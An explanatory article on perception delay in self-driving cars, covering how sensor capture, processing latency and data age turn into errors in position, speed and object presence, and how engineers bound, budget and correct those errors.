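# Perception delay in self-driving cars: how old sensor data limits what the car knows, and how engineers measure and budget the delay

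## Why a self-driving car acts on an old picture of the road

A self-driving car steers and brakes using a world model, which is its onboard computer's picture of which objects are on the road, where they are, how they are moving, and where the car itself is. The computer takes time to build this picture from sensor data, so the road has already changed by the time the picture is ready. Perception delay is the general term for this lag, which engineers measure in milliseconds (ms), or thousandths of a second.

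A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 3 m in 100 ms. If another car comes towards it at the same speed, the gap between them shrinks by 6 m in that time. A world model that is 100 ms old therefore places the oncoming car 6 m too far away, unless the software corrects for the delay.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) describes an extreme case. General-purpose AI models, of the kind behind chatbots, drove a Toyota Corolla round a course of cones in a car park, and the car could keep rolling while a model worked out its next command. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the only model to finish the course, the car travelled a median of about 4 m at roughly walking pace from when the model's latest image was captured to when its command was accepted. In an earlier trial, the car rolled 2.4 m during planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering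 no longer matched the start of the planned path. Purpose-built driving systems have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they usually need tenths of a second rather than several seconds.

For engineers the problem has two halves. How accurate can the world model be, given its age, and how old may it safely be?

### Cameras, lidar and radar

Most of the data comes from three kinds of sensor. A camera captures colour and fine detail, such as the lettering on a sign or the state of a traffic light. A single image does not measure distance directly, and darkness, glare and fog all degrade it. Cameras usually record 30 to 60 frames a second, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025).

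Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces around the car. It works by day or night, and typical units deliver 10 to 20 scans a second.

Radar does something similar with radio waves, and it also measures speed directly from the frequency shift that a moving object causes in the echo. It works in rain, fog and darkness but shows an object's shape only coarsely. It usually produces 10 to 30 frames a second.

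Not every car carries all three. Tesla is relying on cameras alone, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), while the driverless-taxi operator Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that safe driving at scale needs all three. No sensor delivers new data between frames. If a lidar scans 10 times a second, a car travelling at 30 m/s moves 3 m between scans, before any computer processes the data.

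### From capture to the brakes

Capturing sensor data is the first step of a loop that repeats many times a second. *Rise of the Autonomous Machines* (Liu and Gaudiot, 2021) sets out the steps and their rates for a self-driving car, and *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) describes much the same steps in Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead, close to the kerb.

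Detection software takes in camera images and lidar point clouds (30 and 10 a second, respectively, in Liu and Gaudiot's scheme). It produces a separate list of objects from each, so a cyclist 20 m ahead appears as a patch in the image and as a cluster of lidar points. Radar adds its own detections. Sensor fusion merges all these lists, so that the patch and the cluster become one cyclist with one position. Tracking compares the merged list with earlier ones to produce the cyclist's path so far and estimate their speed and direction. Meanwhile, localisation software uses satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar to work out the position of the self-driving car itself, called the ego vehicle. The tracked objects and the ego vehicle's position together make up the world model.

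Prediction uses the tracks to produce likely futures, such as the cyclist riding straight on or swinging out round a parked van. Planning combines these with the ego vehicle's position to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Control turns the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes, and the hardware then has to respond. In *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, Yu, Hu and colleagues measured this final delay on the small electric pods and shuttles that their company operates. The vehicle's internal network took about 1 ms to carry a command, and the mechanical parts took about 19 ms to start reacting.

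In Liu and Gaudiot's scheme, tracking, prediction and planning run ten times a second, but commands go to the vehicle a hundred times a second. About ten commands in a row therefore follow from one plan, each based on slightly older data than the one before, so a high command rate indicates little about how fresh the data is. If detection misses its deadline, control must still issue a command every 10 ms, and the car is then "essentially driving blindly", as Liu and Gaudiot put it.

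### Separate programs or a single network

The chain just described is a modular pipeline, made up of separate programs whose jobs were defined by engineers. The alternative is a single neural network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or driving commands, without what *RT-VLA* (2026) calls the "hand-designed decomposition" into perception, prediction, planning and control. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that have taken this approach. Engineers call such networks "end-to-end", but the term "end-to-end latency" applies to both designs. It means the time from capture to the driving command computed from that capture.

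Waymo's design, described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), lies between the two. Its large networks are trained together but still output explicit objects and road features, so that a separate program can check each proposed trajectory. A fast network fuses the sensor data. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, supplies hints about rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, but Waymo considers models of this type "too slow for real-time control". The car can therefore have information of quite different ages at the same moment.

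Replacing the separate programs with one network does not remove the delay. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a single network that turns camera images into a trajectory, at 717 ms per frame on a high-end graphics card. The network first encodes the images, then loads them into a language model, writes out a short chain of reasoning piece by piece, and refines a trajectory in repeated passes. The reasoning took 272 ms. Li and colleagues cut the total to 151 ms with little change in accuracy by reusing work from earlier frames, drafting the reasoning in blocks and skipping redundant passes, among other changes. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 99 ms for the network's previous version on similar hardware, just under the 100 ms it treats as the typical limit for real-time driving. The gap between 99 and 717 ms for two versions of one network suggests that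 such figures depend heavily on the exact set-up.

Better AI does not remove this problem, because slower networks often give better answers. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed a range of public driving networks on one type of graphics card. Compact networks took 63 to 85 ms per plan, while networks built on large vision-language or video models took 485 ms to just over 4 seconds. The larger networks scored higher on a benchmark of recorded drives that rates safety, comfort and progress but not computing time. The best of them scored 91.2 out of 100 and took 947 ms, while the best compact network scored 88.1 and took 85 ms.

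Huang and colleagues set a limit on end-to-end latency for tests on a full-size vehicle, measured from the capture of the newest frame to the finished plan. The two highest-scoring candidates exceeded the limit, and neither completed a trip.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time the computer takes to process one frame, and throughput is the number of frames it processes per second. The two are easy to confuse, so people can overlook a long latency when throughput is high.

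A computer can finish 30 frames a second even if each frame takes 200 ms to process. A new result comes out every 33 ms, but it describes the road as it was 200 ms earlier. The computer keeps up this rate by pipelining, which means working on several frames at once, each at a different processing step. In this case it works on six frames at once (30 per second × 0.2 seconds).

Yu and colleagues required their shuttles' computers to produce ten commands a second, a rate that pipelining made relatively easy to reach. But the computing latency averaged 164 ms and reached 740 ms at worst. At its typical speed of 5.6 m/s, a shuttle travels 0.9 m during the average delay and 4.1 m during the longest.

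Without pipelining, latency determines throughput. Alpamayo 1.5 takes 717 ms per frame, so it delivers 1.4 results a second. A second computer working on alternate frames would double the throughput, but each result would still be 717 ms old when it arrived.

Raising the throughput of one step can make the data older. Liu and colleagues explain that planning in Apollo takes on the order of 100 ms. If fusion sent a new object list for every camera image, 20 to 30 times a second, the lists would queue up and planning would always work on stale ones. Apollo therefore runs fusion ten times a second, in step with the lidar, but objects that only the cameras have picked up then take longer to reach planning.

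### Latency, data age and reaction time

The same imaginary computer, with 30 frames a second and 200 ms of processing per frame, shows the difference between three terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 10 ms after the camera takes a picture.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The camera captures frame A; the road is clear |
| 10 ms | The pedestrian steps into the road |
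| 33 ms | The camera captures frame B, the first to show the pedestrian in the road |
| 200 ms | The computer issues the command from frame A |
| 233 ms | The computer issues the command from frame B, and the car starts to brake |
| 267 ms | The command from the next frame, C, takes over |

End-to-end latency is 200 ms for every frame in the table. Reaction time runs from the event on the road to the car's first response, so it includes the wait for the next frame. In this example, reaction time is 223 ms, excluding the few milliseconds the brakes need. If the pedestrian had moved immediately after frame A, it would have been 233 ms.

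Data age at any moment is the time since the car captured the newest data behind its current command. At 233 ms on the timeline, the data age is 200 ms because frame B is that old. It then rises to 233 ms and drops back to 200 ms when the command from frame C takes over.

The longest reaction time and the greatest data age are equal in this example. Researchers in real-time computing study both quantities for chains of programs that pass data along. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) defines maximum reaction time as the longest interval between an external event and the first response to it, and maximum data age as the longest time between acquiring data and using it. According to *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024), recent work has proved the two maxima equivalent, so the match is expected. At any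 given instant, though, the age of the data can be well below its maximum.

Liu and colleagues treat reaction time as the sum of the wait for the next sensor frame, the computing time of the modules, and any time a frame spends stalled behind other work. Their definition of end-to-end latency leaves out the wait for the frame, and they criticise using that latency as a stand-in for reaction time. The example above is also optimistic because it assumes the car brakes on the first frame that shows the pedestrian, whereas driving software often waits for several frames before treating a new object as real.

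Published latency figures need some care because they cover different intervals. Huang and colleagues measure until the plan is finished, while Yu and colleagues use "end-to-end latency" for the whole time from sensing an event until the vehicle stops, including braking. Comparisons with human drivers are even less exact. *TURBO* (2025) gives human reaction times of 390 ms to 1.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues give 700 to 1,500 ms for people and say that automated cars should typically take less than 150 ms. A computing latency of 150 ms would not meet that expectation if the wait for a frame were added to it.

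### Waymo's "pixels-to-actuation" latency

For a passenger or a pedestrian, it makes no difference which step was slow. At least one large operator, Waymo, measures the whole delay from sensor to physical response as a single quantity. *A look under our trunk* (August 2026), in which two Waymo engineering leads describe the computer in the company's driverless cars, uses the term "pixels-to-actuation" latency. The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* explains this as the delay between a photon hitting a sensor and the car acting.

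A Waymo car makes all its driving decisions on board. A chip that Waymo designed cleans up the raw data from the lidar, radar and 13 cameras and runs fusion networks on it before it reaches the main processors. Waymo developed the chip alongside the sensors and algorithms, and says that raw computing power has grown twentyfold in eight years. The computer has two halves that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other fails.

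Waymo also says that it has significantly lowered this latency by optimising "across every percentile". The 99th-percentile figure is the delay that 99 cycles in 100 match or beat, so the claim covers the slowest cycles, known as tail latency, as well as the typical ones. The text is good evidence that Waymo manages the path from sensor to actuator as a whole. But it includes no figure in milliseconds from before or after the improvement, so readers can't tell from it how old the picture is when one of Waymo's cars brakes.

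## How the age of data becomes error in position, speed and presence

Data that is 200 ms old can be almost exactly right or badly wrong. A parked van has not moved in that time, but a motorcycle travelling at 30 m/s has moved 6 m. *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* (2017) notes that age alone cannot fully determine how much a signal has changed. If engineers also know how fast the signal can change, they can work out a bound, which is a limit the error cannot exceed as long as certain assumptions hold.

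### How long a stored value stays valid

The basic theory comes from real-time computing, the study of computers that must keep pace with physical events. According to *Time triggered architecture*, Hermann Kopetz and his co-author Kim introduced the concept of temporal accuracy around the time of MARS, a real-time computing research project that began in 1979.

Kopetz and Puschner (2024), in *Real-Time System Modeling 2*, a set of lecture slides, define a stored value as temporally accurate if the real quantity had that value at some point within a recent stretch of time. The length of this stretch is the temporal accuracy interval, or validity interval. A value inside its validity interval may be out of date, but only by a limited amount:

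largest error = fastest possible rate of change × validity interval

Designers use this formula in reverse. They decide how much error they can tolerate and divide it by the fastest rate of change. Kopetz and Puschner give these values for a car engine:

| Quantity | Fastest change | Tolerated error | Validity interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston position | 6,000 revolutions per minute | 0.1° | 3 microseconds |
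| Accelerator pedal position | 100% per second | 1% | 10 ms |
| Engine load | 50% per second | 1% | 20 ms |
| Oil temperature | 10% per minute | 1% | 6 seconds |

Within one engine, the longest interval is two million times the shortest. Lee (2010), in *Real-Time Entities and Images*, describes the interval as a guarantee that the error will stay within the chosen accuracy until the interval ends.

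Kopetz and Puschner recommend that the error from delay should be about as large as the sensor's own measurement error. This standard is very strict on the road. If a car approaches at 30 m/s and a lidar measures its distance to within 3 cm, the measurement stays valid for only 1 ms, but driving software takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds to process a frame. When a system can't deliver data within the validity interval, they prescribe state estimation, which for moving objects means extrapolating the present value from the old one and its rate of change.

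Some databases store such limits next to the data. *A Framework to model real-time databases* (Idoudi, Louati and colleagues, 2010) gives an air traffic control example in which each sensor value has a timestamp, a validity duration and a maximum error. An aircraft's speed expires after 5 seconds and its altitude after 20, unless a new reading arrives. The database can also skip an update if the new speed is within 5 km/h of the stored one.

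To calculate the age of data correctly, software has to count from the instant when the measured quantity had the recorded value. If it counts from a later timestamp, it underestimates the age. Ratasich, Platzer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* that the timestamp can be later than the true instant, which is usually unknown. For the eight sonar sensors on a small robot, they allowed a delay of up to 80 ms, or 10 ms per sensor, mostly because sound needs about 9 ms to cover the sensors' 3 m range.

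### A car braking for a rock

Kopetz and Steiner (2024), in *Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example of software that ignores the age of its data. A car is travelling at 25 m/s when its radar measures a rock 100 m ahead. To stop in that distance, the car needs a constant deceleration of speed² ÷ (2 × distance), which is 625 ÷ 200, or about 3.1 m/s². But the computer takes one second to produce the command, and the car covers 25 m in that time. The brakes then apply the deceleration calculated for 100 m when only 75 m remain, and the car hits the rock at about 45 km/h.

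The software can correct for the delay by extrapolating the distance to the rock before it calculates the braking. It predicts that the rock will be 75 m away when the brakes act, so it commands a deceleration of about 4.2 m/s², and the car stops in time. To do this, it needs to predict when its command will take effect, including the delays in the sensor and the brakes. That is easy if the computer runs on a fixed schedule. If the computing time depends on the input, the software has to estimate when the command will take effect, and Kopetz and Steiner expect a larger extrapolation error.

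Even with a delay of 100 ms instead of one second, the same uncorrected braking would end in a collision at about 14 km/h, because the impact speed falls only with the square root of the delay. A real car would recalculate many times and brake harder as the shortfall became apparent, so it would probably stop, but it would have used up some of its braking reserve.

### Bounds on position and speed

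Let τ (the Greek letter tau) stand for the age of the data, in seconds. The simplest thing software can do is hold the last measured position, which means using it unchanged. Since capture, the object can have moved no further than its maximum speed v multiplied by τ:

position error ≤ v × τ

If the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 30 m/s with data that is 100 ms old, the error in the distance between them is up to 3 m. The error depends on the relative speed of the two vehicles, because a collision depends on the gap between them. When the car ahead drives at the same speed as the ego vehicle, the gap does not change and the old distance measurement stays correct.

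Extrapolation at constant velocity does much better. The software multiplies the object's estimated speed by τ and adds the result to the old position. This leaves two sources of error:

- **The speed estimate may be wrong.** If it is off by e, the position error grows by e every second and reaches e × τ.
- **The object may brake, accelerate or turn after capture.** If its acceleration is at most a, its speed can change by up to a × τ. This change starts at zero and builds up steadily, so on average it is half as large, or ½ × a × τ. Multiplying by τ again gives the extra distance, ½ × a × τ².

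Together these give the bounds:

position error ≤ ½ × a × τ² + e × τ

speed error ≤ a × τ + e

The sensor's own position error adds to the error caused by delay, but it does not grow as the data ages. The value of a includes only acceleration that the software has not modelled. If the software models a car as braking at 3 m/s² and the driver then brakes at 8 m/s², a is 5 m/s².

Suppose the car ahead starts to brake at 8 m/s² just after the sensor captures it. After 300 ms, it is 0.36 m closer than the extrapolated position and 2.4 m/s slower than the world model indicates. The position error is small, but the gap is closing 2.4 m/s faster than the planning software assumes. The table compares several data ages.

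| Data age | Position held, 30 m/s | Extrapolated, braking at 8 m/s² | Extrapolated, speed estimate off by 0.5 m/s | Speed error from the braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1.5 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 100 ms | 3 m | 0.04 m | 0.05 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 300 ms | 9 m | 0.36 m | 0.15 m | 2.4 m/s |
| 500 ms | 15 m | 1 m | 0.25 m | 4 m/s |
| 1,000 ms | 30 m | 4 m | 0.5 m | 8 m/s |

With these numbers, error in the speed estimate contributes more to the position error than braking does until the data is 125 ms old. A good speed measurement is therefore especially useful in a system with a short delay. If the speed estimate is poor enough, extrapolation can increase the position error. For a stationary pedestrian the software has only just detected, the old position may be a better guess than the extrapolated one.

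Timing errors can also distort the speed estimate. If an object moves 3 m in 100 ms but one of the two timestamps is off by 10 ms, the software calculates a speed of about 27 or 33 m/s instead of 30 and uses it to extrapolate the object's position. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025), by Fan, Zuo and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Zoox, reports that misaligned sensor data makes object states inconsistent and severely degrades the predicted trajectories.

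In two dimensions, the acceleration term becomes a circle around the extrapolated position. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) uses a circle whose centre moves at the object's last known velocity and whose radius is ½ × a × τ², where a is a single limit on acceleration in all directions. With the paper's example limit of 10 m/s², the radius is 5 cm after 100 ms and 45 cm after 300 ms.

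The right value for a is hard to determine. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) notes that it depends on the traffic, the grip of the tyres and the driver's preferences, and proposes estimating it from each vehicle's past accelerations. This makes the circle smaller, but the circle no longer covers the true worst case, because a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still brake hard. For delays of a few hundred milliseconds, the physical limit seems the better choice, since it adds only some tens of centimetres. Even that limit is too low if the car ahead crashes into something, because a collision can stop a car much faster than its brakes can.

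### When the ego vehicle turns

Sensors measure where objects are relative to the car, so the car's own rotation can also cause position errors. Suppose the car is turning at 20 degrees per second and its software uses the current heading to place 50 ms old data on the map. The car has turned 1 degree since the data was captured, so an object 50 m away appears about 0.9 m to one side of its true position (50 m × tan 1°). That could be enough to put a parked car partly in the wrong lane. At 100 m, the error doubles.

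This happens even if nothing else on the road moves. The car can measure its own rotation, so the software can look up the heading at capture time and use that instead. Errors in the measured rotation and in the clocks remain. A 5 ms error in the capture time still shifts the object by about 9 cm.

Errors in the car's estimate of its own position have wider effects because every later step uses that estimate. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes how even a small localisation delay becomes a significant position error at racing speeds. The planner may then choose an aggressive path from an outdated starting point, with little room left for correction.

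### The sawtooth

So far τ has been a fixed number, but data age rises between results and drops when a new one arrives, as in the earlier camera example. *Age of Information*, a survey of research on data freshness (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020), describes this pattern as a sawtooth.

Suppose a lidar scans every 100 ms and the computer takes 150 ms to process each scan. The age of the data then ranges from 150 ms (the latency) to 250 ms (the latency plus one update period) and averages 200 ms.

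A worst-case bound has to use the peak age. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² just after capture, the position error is 0.09 m at 150 ms and 0.25 m at 250 ms. The age rises by two thirds, but the error almost triples because it grows with the square of the age.

The sawtooth also determines when a stored value is safe to use. According to Kopetz and Puschner, software can use a value at any moment if its validity interval is longer than the latency plus the update period (250 ms here). If the interval is 200 ms, the value is valid only for the first half of each cycle, so the software needs to check its age before using it. If the interval is shorter than 150 ms, the value has already expired when it arrives.

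Processing times vary in practice, so the teeth of the age sawtooth are uneven. Yates and colleagues show that the peak age equals the time between two successive captures plus the latency of the newer capture. A single slow frame therefore raises the peak, even if the computer processed the previous frame quickly. If the next lidar scan takes 300 ms instead of 150 ms, the peak age rises to 400 ms and the position error caused by the braking car rises to 0.64 m.

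Slow processing can also make the software skip frames. *ADPerf* (2025) describes driving software that finishes its current frame, then takes the newest one waiting and drops any in between. One dropped scan would raise the peak data age in the lidar example to 350 ms, even if the latency returned to normal immediately.

*SWIFT* (2026) measured how the age of data affects driving plans as a whole. The study tested a driving model on scene information 0 to 0.7 seconds old, with and without fresh camera images. Averaged over the seven non-zero ages, the fresh images raised the rating of the model's plans by 0.07 points, and the 95% confidence interval only just excluded zero. At 0.7 seconds the gain was 0.20 points. For scale, a fine-tuned version of the model scored about 8.1 with no delay. The gain from fresh images is modest but seems to be larger when the scene information is older, as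 the formulas would suggest.

### How variance grows

Object-tracking software usually needs an estimate of the likely error as well as the largest possible error. A common tool is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates an object's position and speed along with the uncertainty in each. It expresses uncertainty as a variance, which is the average squared error. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error.

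The uncertainty grows whenever the filter extrapolates and shrinks when new data arrives. *Remote State Estimation over a Wearing Channel* (2025) gives the general rule that the uncertainty P becomes A P Aᵀ + Q after a time step without new data. Here P is a matrix that holds the variances, A is the motion model (Aᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), and Q is the uncertainty from everything the model leaves out.

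Take an object that the filter extrapolates at constant velocity, and suppose that it has some unknown but steady acceleration. The rule then gives:

position variance after τ = σp² + 2τc + τ²σv² + ¼τ⁴σa²

- σp² is the variance of the position at capture. It is there from the start and does not grow.
- 2τc accounts for the link between position error and speed error, where c is their covariance. It is usually positive because the filter works out both from the same measurements. If a measured position is too far forward, the estimated speed tends to be too high as well, and extrapolation compounds the two mistakes.
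- τ²σv² comes from uncertainty about the speed, and corresponds to e × τ in the worst-case bound.
- ¼τ⁴σa² comes from the unknown acceleration, and corresponds to ½ × a × τ².

For example, an object's position might have a standard deviation of 0.1 m at capture and its speed 0.5 m/s, with a typical unknown acceleration of 2 m/s². If we ignore c, the standard deviation of the position is 0.11 m after 100 ms, 0.20 m after 300 ms and 1.1 m after one second. If the acceleration fluctuates quickly instead of staying steady, its effects partly cancel, and the last term grows with τ³ rather than τ⁴.

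Yates and colleagues explain that as data ages, the estimation error levels off for a stable system, one that tends to return to its normal state, but grows exponentially for an unstable one. A car's sideways position in its lane probably behaves like a stable system, at least while the driver keeps steering back to the middle, but nothing similar corrects its position along the road.

The same calculation can include uncertainty about the age itself. In *Design by Uncertainty*, Ulbrich, Franzmann and colleagues treat jitter as another source of measurement error and combine it with the sensor's error by taking the root of the sum of their squares. For an object moving at 30 m/s, a timing uncertainty of 5 ms amounts to 0.15 m of position error, and combining this with a sensor error of 0.1 m gives 0.18 m. They tested the approach by fusing two copies of one signal, one with added jitter.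 The error stayed bounded when they took the jitter into account, but otherwise kept growing as the jitter increased.

### When to use a worst case and when a variance

Sensor fusion and tracking need variances to weight each measurement. A worst-case bound doesn't help with the weighting because it includes no information about which errors are likely.

Planning requires estimates of both where other vehicles will probably go and where they could go. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020), the ordinary plan uses probabilities, while the fail-safe plan must avoid every place another vehicle could reach within its physical limits and the traffic rules. Orzechowski and colleagues argue that a car should follow its intended path only while it can prove that a fail-safe manoeuvre remains available.

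The choice also depends on how far ahead the software must look. If acceleration is limited to 10 m/s², the circle of reachable positions has a radius of 45 cm after 0.3 seconds but 45 m after 3 seconds. A car that had to avoid all of the larger circle could hardly drive in traffic. Worst-case bounds are practical for perception delay but quickly become useless for longer forecasts, unless traffic rules or other knowledge narrow them. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025), for instance, narrows the set of possible positions by estimating each vehicle's behaviour as it drives.

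*Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that probabilistic predictions are not guaranteed to cover the path a vehicle actually takes. In the Kalman filter example, braking at 8 m/s² is four times the typical unknown acceleration. If accelerations followed a normal distribution, one that large would occur about once in 16,000 cases. Emergency braking doesn't follow such a distribution, and it tends to happen when the ego vehicle most needs accurate perception.

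The data age used in the formulas has a similar problem. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, explain that processing times vary so much with the scene and the hardware that planning for a fixed worst case is too pessimistic and planning for the average is unsafe. They favour stating the probability that a delay exceeds a given value. On this view, the 0.36 m bound holds only in cycles where the data is no more than 300 ms old, and engineers must also state how often it is older.

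### Objects that are missing from the picture

All of these formulas start from a measured position. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van just after capture, the world model contains no pedestrian, so there is no position to extrapolate and no variance to grow. The opposite error occurs when the world model still contains someone who has already disappeared behind the van.

Kopetz and Puschner also ask how long the observation "the traffic light is green" stays accurate. A light switches from green to yellow abruptly, so there is no maximum rate of change to put into the formula, and the light could change a millisecond after capture. Knowing the signal's timing can help. If yellow always lasts 3 seconds, a light that was green 250 ms ago may now be yellow but cannot be red.

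Engineers can at least limit how long the error about the pedestrian lasts. In the lidar example, waiting for the next scan and processing it take at most 250 ms in total. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), the ego vehicle travels 3.5 m in that time. It travels farther if the software needs more frames to confirm the detection.

Sensors with different delays can also give conflicting readings about whether an object is present. Ratasich and colleagues briefly placed an obstacle in front of their robot while a monitoring program compared its sensors. The program reported faults partly because the sonar's timestamps were late when the obstacle appeared and too early when it disappeared.

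Orzechowski and colleagues handle unseen objects by assuming that they exist. Their software finds places where a mapped lane leaves the car's field of view and a vehicle with right of way could be hiding. At each one, it adds a virtual vehicle with a range of possible positions, directions and speeds, then calculates everywhere that vehicle could go. Old data enlarges this area because the field of view is also out of date. If the latest processed scan is 250 ms old, a hidden vehicle moving at 10 m/s could have come 2.5 m into the open since it was taken, so the car can't treat that strip as empty even though the scan shows nothing there.

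This method makes the car drive more cautiously, which Orzechowski and colleagues accept for the first years of automated cars. It also covers hidden vehicles only on mapped lanes, so it would not cover a pedestrian between parked vans. To include pedestrians, engineers would have to assume how fast a person might emerge from any gap. The car will drive very slowly through most city streets if they allow for a sprinting child at every parked van, but a lower assumed speed, such as an adult's walking pace, will sometimes be wrong.

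## How sensors capture time, and how their clocks are kept together

A lidar that scans 10 times a second takes 100 ms to turn once, so the first points in a scan are already 100 ms old when the scan is complete. The lidar examples so far have simplified this by treating each scan as a single instant. Cameras and radars also take time to collect a frame. To calculate how old a measurement is, software needs the time when that part of the frame was captured, from a clock synchronized with the clocks of the other sensors.

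### What happens during one frame

A camera collects light for a short exposure time, and anything that moves across the image during that time blurs. Fan and colleagues at Zoox use exposures of 5 to 15 ms, during which a car crossing the view at 30 m/s moves 15 to 45 cm. The blur is usually worst at night, when the camera needs the longest exposures.

These cameras also have a rolling shutter, so each row of the image starts and stops exposing 25 microseconds after the previous one. In an image with 1,000 rows, the bottom row is 25 ms later than the top row. A crossing car that fills 200 of the rows moves 15 cm between the exposure of its roof and that of its wheels, so it looks slanted. A global shutter exposes every row at once, which removes the slant but not the blur.

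A single timestamp cannot be right for every row of the image. Zoox's timestamp marks the moment when the first row stops exposing. With a 10 ms exposure and 1,000 rows, the middle of the first row's exposure comes 5 ms before the timestamp, and the middle of the last row's comes 20 ms after it.

A lidar takes longer to capture a frame because it fires its laser pulses in sequence. *NM-LIO* (2026), a method for locating a vehicle with several lidars and motion sensors, gives example rates of 200,000 points and 10 scans per second. At those rates, each scan contains 20,000 points, each with its own capture time, and a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m during the scan. Turning can matter as much as speed. *LiDAR point clouds correction acquired from a moving car* (2017) calculates that a turn of 25 degrees per second shifts points 50 m away by 2.19 m over one scan.

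Radar needs time to measure speed because it has to listen to the echo long enough to tell two similar frequencies apart. The smallest speed difference it can resolve is the wavelength divided by twice the listening time. For a typical car radar at 77 GHz, with a wavelength of 3.9 mm, 20 ms of listening gives a resolution of about 0.1 m/s. An object approaching at 30 m/s comes 60 cm closer in those 20 ms, so listening longer to measure speed more precisely makes it less certain when the measured position was correct.

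Software can stretch the interval much further. Radar returns are sparse, so Fan and colleagues combine one second of them into a single point cloud. The oldest returns from a car driving at 30 m/s then lie 30 m behind the newest. Each return keeps its time offset, which the detection network receives as an input.

### Correcting a lidar sweep point by point

Software can undo the distortion from the ego vehicle's movement because the car can measure that movement. *NM-LIO* uses an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, and works through the sweep as follows:

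1. It reads the capture time of a lidar point.
2. It takes the car's last known position, heading and speed, and uses the inertial data to carry them forward to that time.
3. It calculates how far the car moved and turned between that point and the last point of the sweep.
4. It shifts and rotates the point to match.

Suppose the lidar measures a wall 20 m ahead, 60 ms before the end of the sweep, while the car drives towards it at 30 m/s. The car covers 1.8 m in that time, so the corrected distance is 18.2 m. After the software has corrected every point this way, the sweep looks as if the lidar had captured all of it at the final moment.

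A simpler version assumes that the car's velocity stays constant during the sweep. The lidar maker Ouster warns in *Motion Compensation* that this assumption fails completely during sudden braking, in sharp turns or over a pothole. That seems too strong for braking, since even hard braking changes the distance travelled in 100 ms by only about 4 cm. Rotation is a bigger danger, since a pothole that tips the lidar by 1 degree causes as large an error as the turning car in the earlier example.

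The correction assumes that everything the lidar hits is standing still. For a moving object, it leaves an error and can even create one that the raw sweep didn't have. Suppose another car keeps pace beside the ego vehicle at 30 m/s. The distance between them never changes, so the raw sweep shows the other car in the right place. If the beam hits that car 80 ms before the end of the sweep, the software moves that car's points back by 2.4 m, as it would for a wall, and so places the car where it was on the road when the beam hit it.

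*HiMo* (Zhang, Khoche and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest distortion at the object's speed divided by the scan rate, or 3 m for 30 m/s and 10 scans a second. Most objects keep roughly their true shape because the beam passes over them quickly. A car 4.5 m long, seen side-on from 20 m away, takes up about 13 degrees of the circle. The beam crosses it in 3.6 ms, so at 30 m/s the car appears about 11 cm too long or too short. The distortion reaches the full 3 m only if the object lies where the sweep starts and ends, because the lidar then records part of it at the start of the 100 ms and part at the end.

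Using several lidars can also make a moving object appear twice. If two lidars point in opposite directions as they turn, they scan the same object 50 ms apart, so a car moving at 30 m/s appears in two places 1.5 m apart. Zhang and colleagues found such double images in a public dataset and in data from heavy vehicles made by Scania.

They correct this by estimating how each point moves from one sweep to the next, which researchers call scene flow. The software divides this movement by the scan interval to get the point's velocity. It then moves the point by that velocity multiplied by the time between the point's capture and the end of the sweep. Zhang and colleagues describe their newest flow estimator as fast enough for real-time use. An error of 5 m/s in the estimated velocity would still misplace the earliest points by half a metre.

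### Timestamps at capture, transmission and arrival

All of these corrections need the true capture time, and a timestamp may mark something else. Suppose a camera takes 30 ms to read out and process an image before sending it, and the image then takes between 5 and 20 ms to reach the driving software. If the software treats the timestamp as the capture time, it makes these errors for an object with a relative speed of 30 m/s:

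| When the device makes the timestamp | Timing error | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| At capture | Only the error of the clock | Usually negligible |
| At transmission | 30 ms | 0.9 m |
| On arrival | 35 to 50 ms | 1.05 to 1.5 m |

Engineers can measure a constant delay once and subtract it, so a transmission timestamp can still be useful. Variable delay is harder to remove. In the example, subtracting the average delay from the arrival timestamps leaves an error of up to 7.5 ms either way, or about 23 cm.

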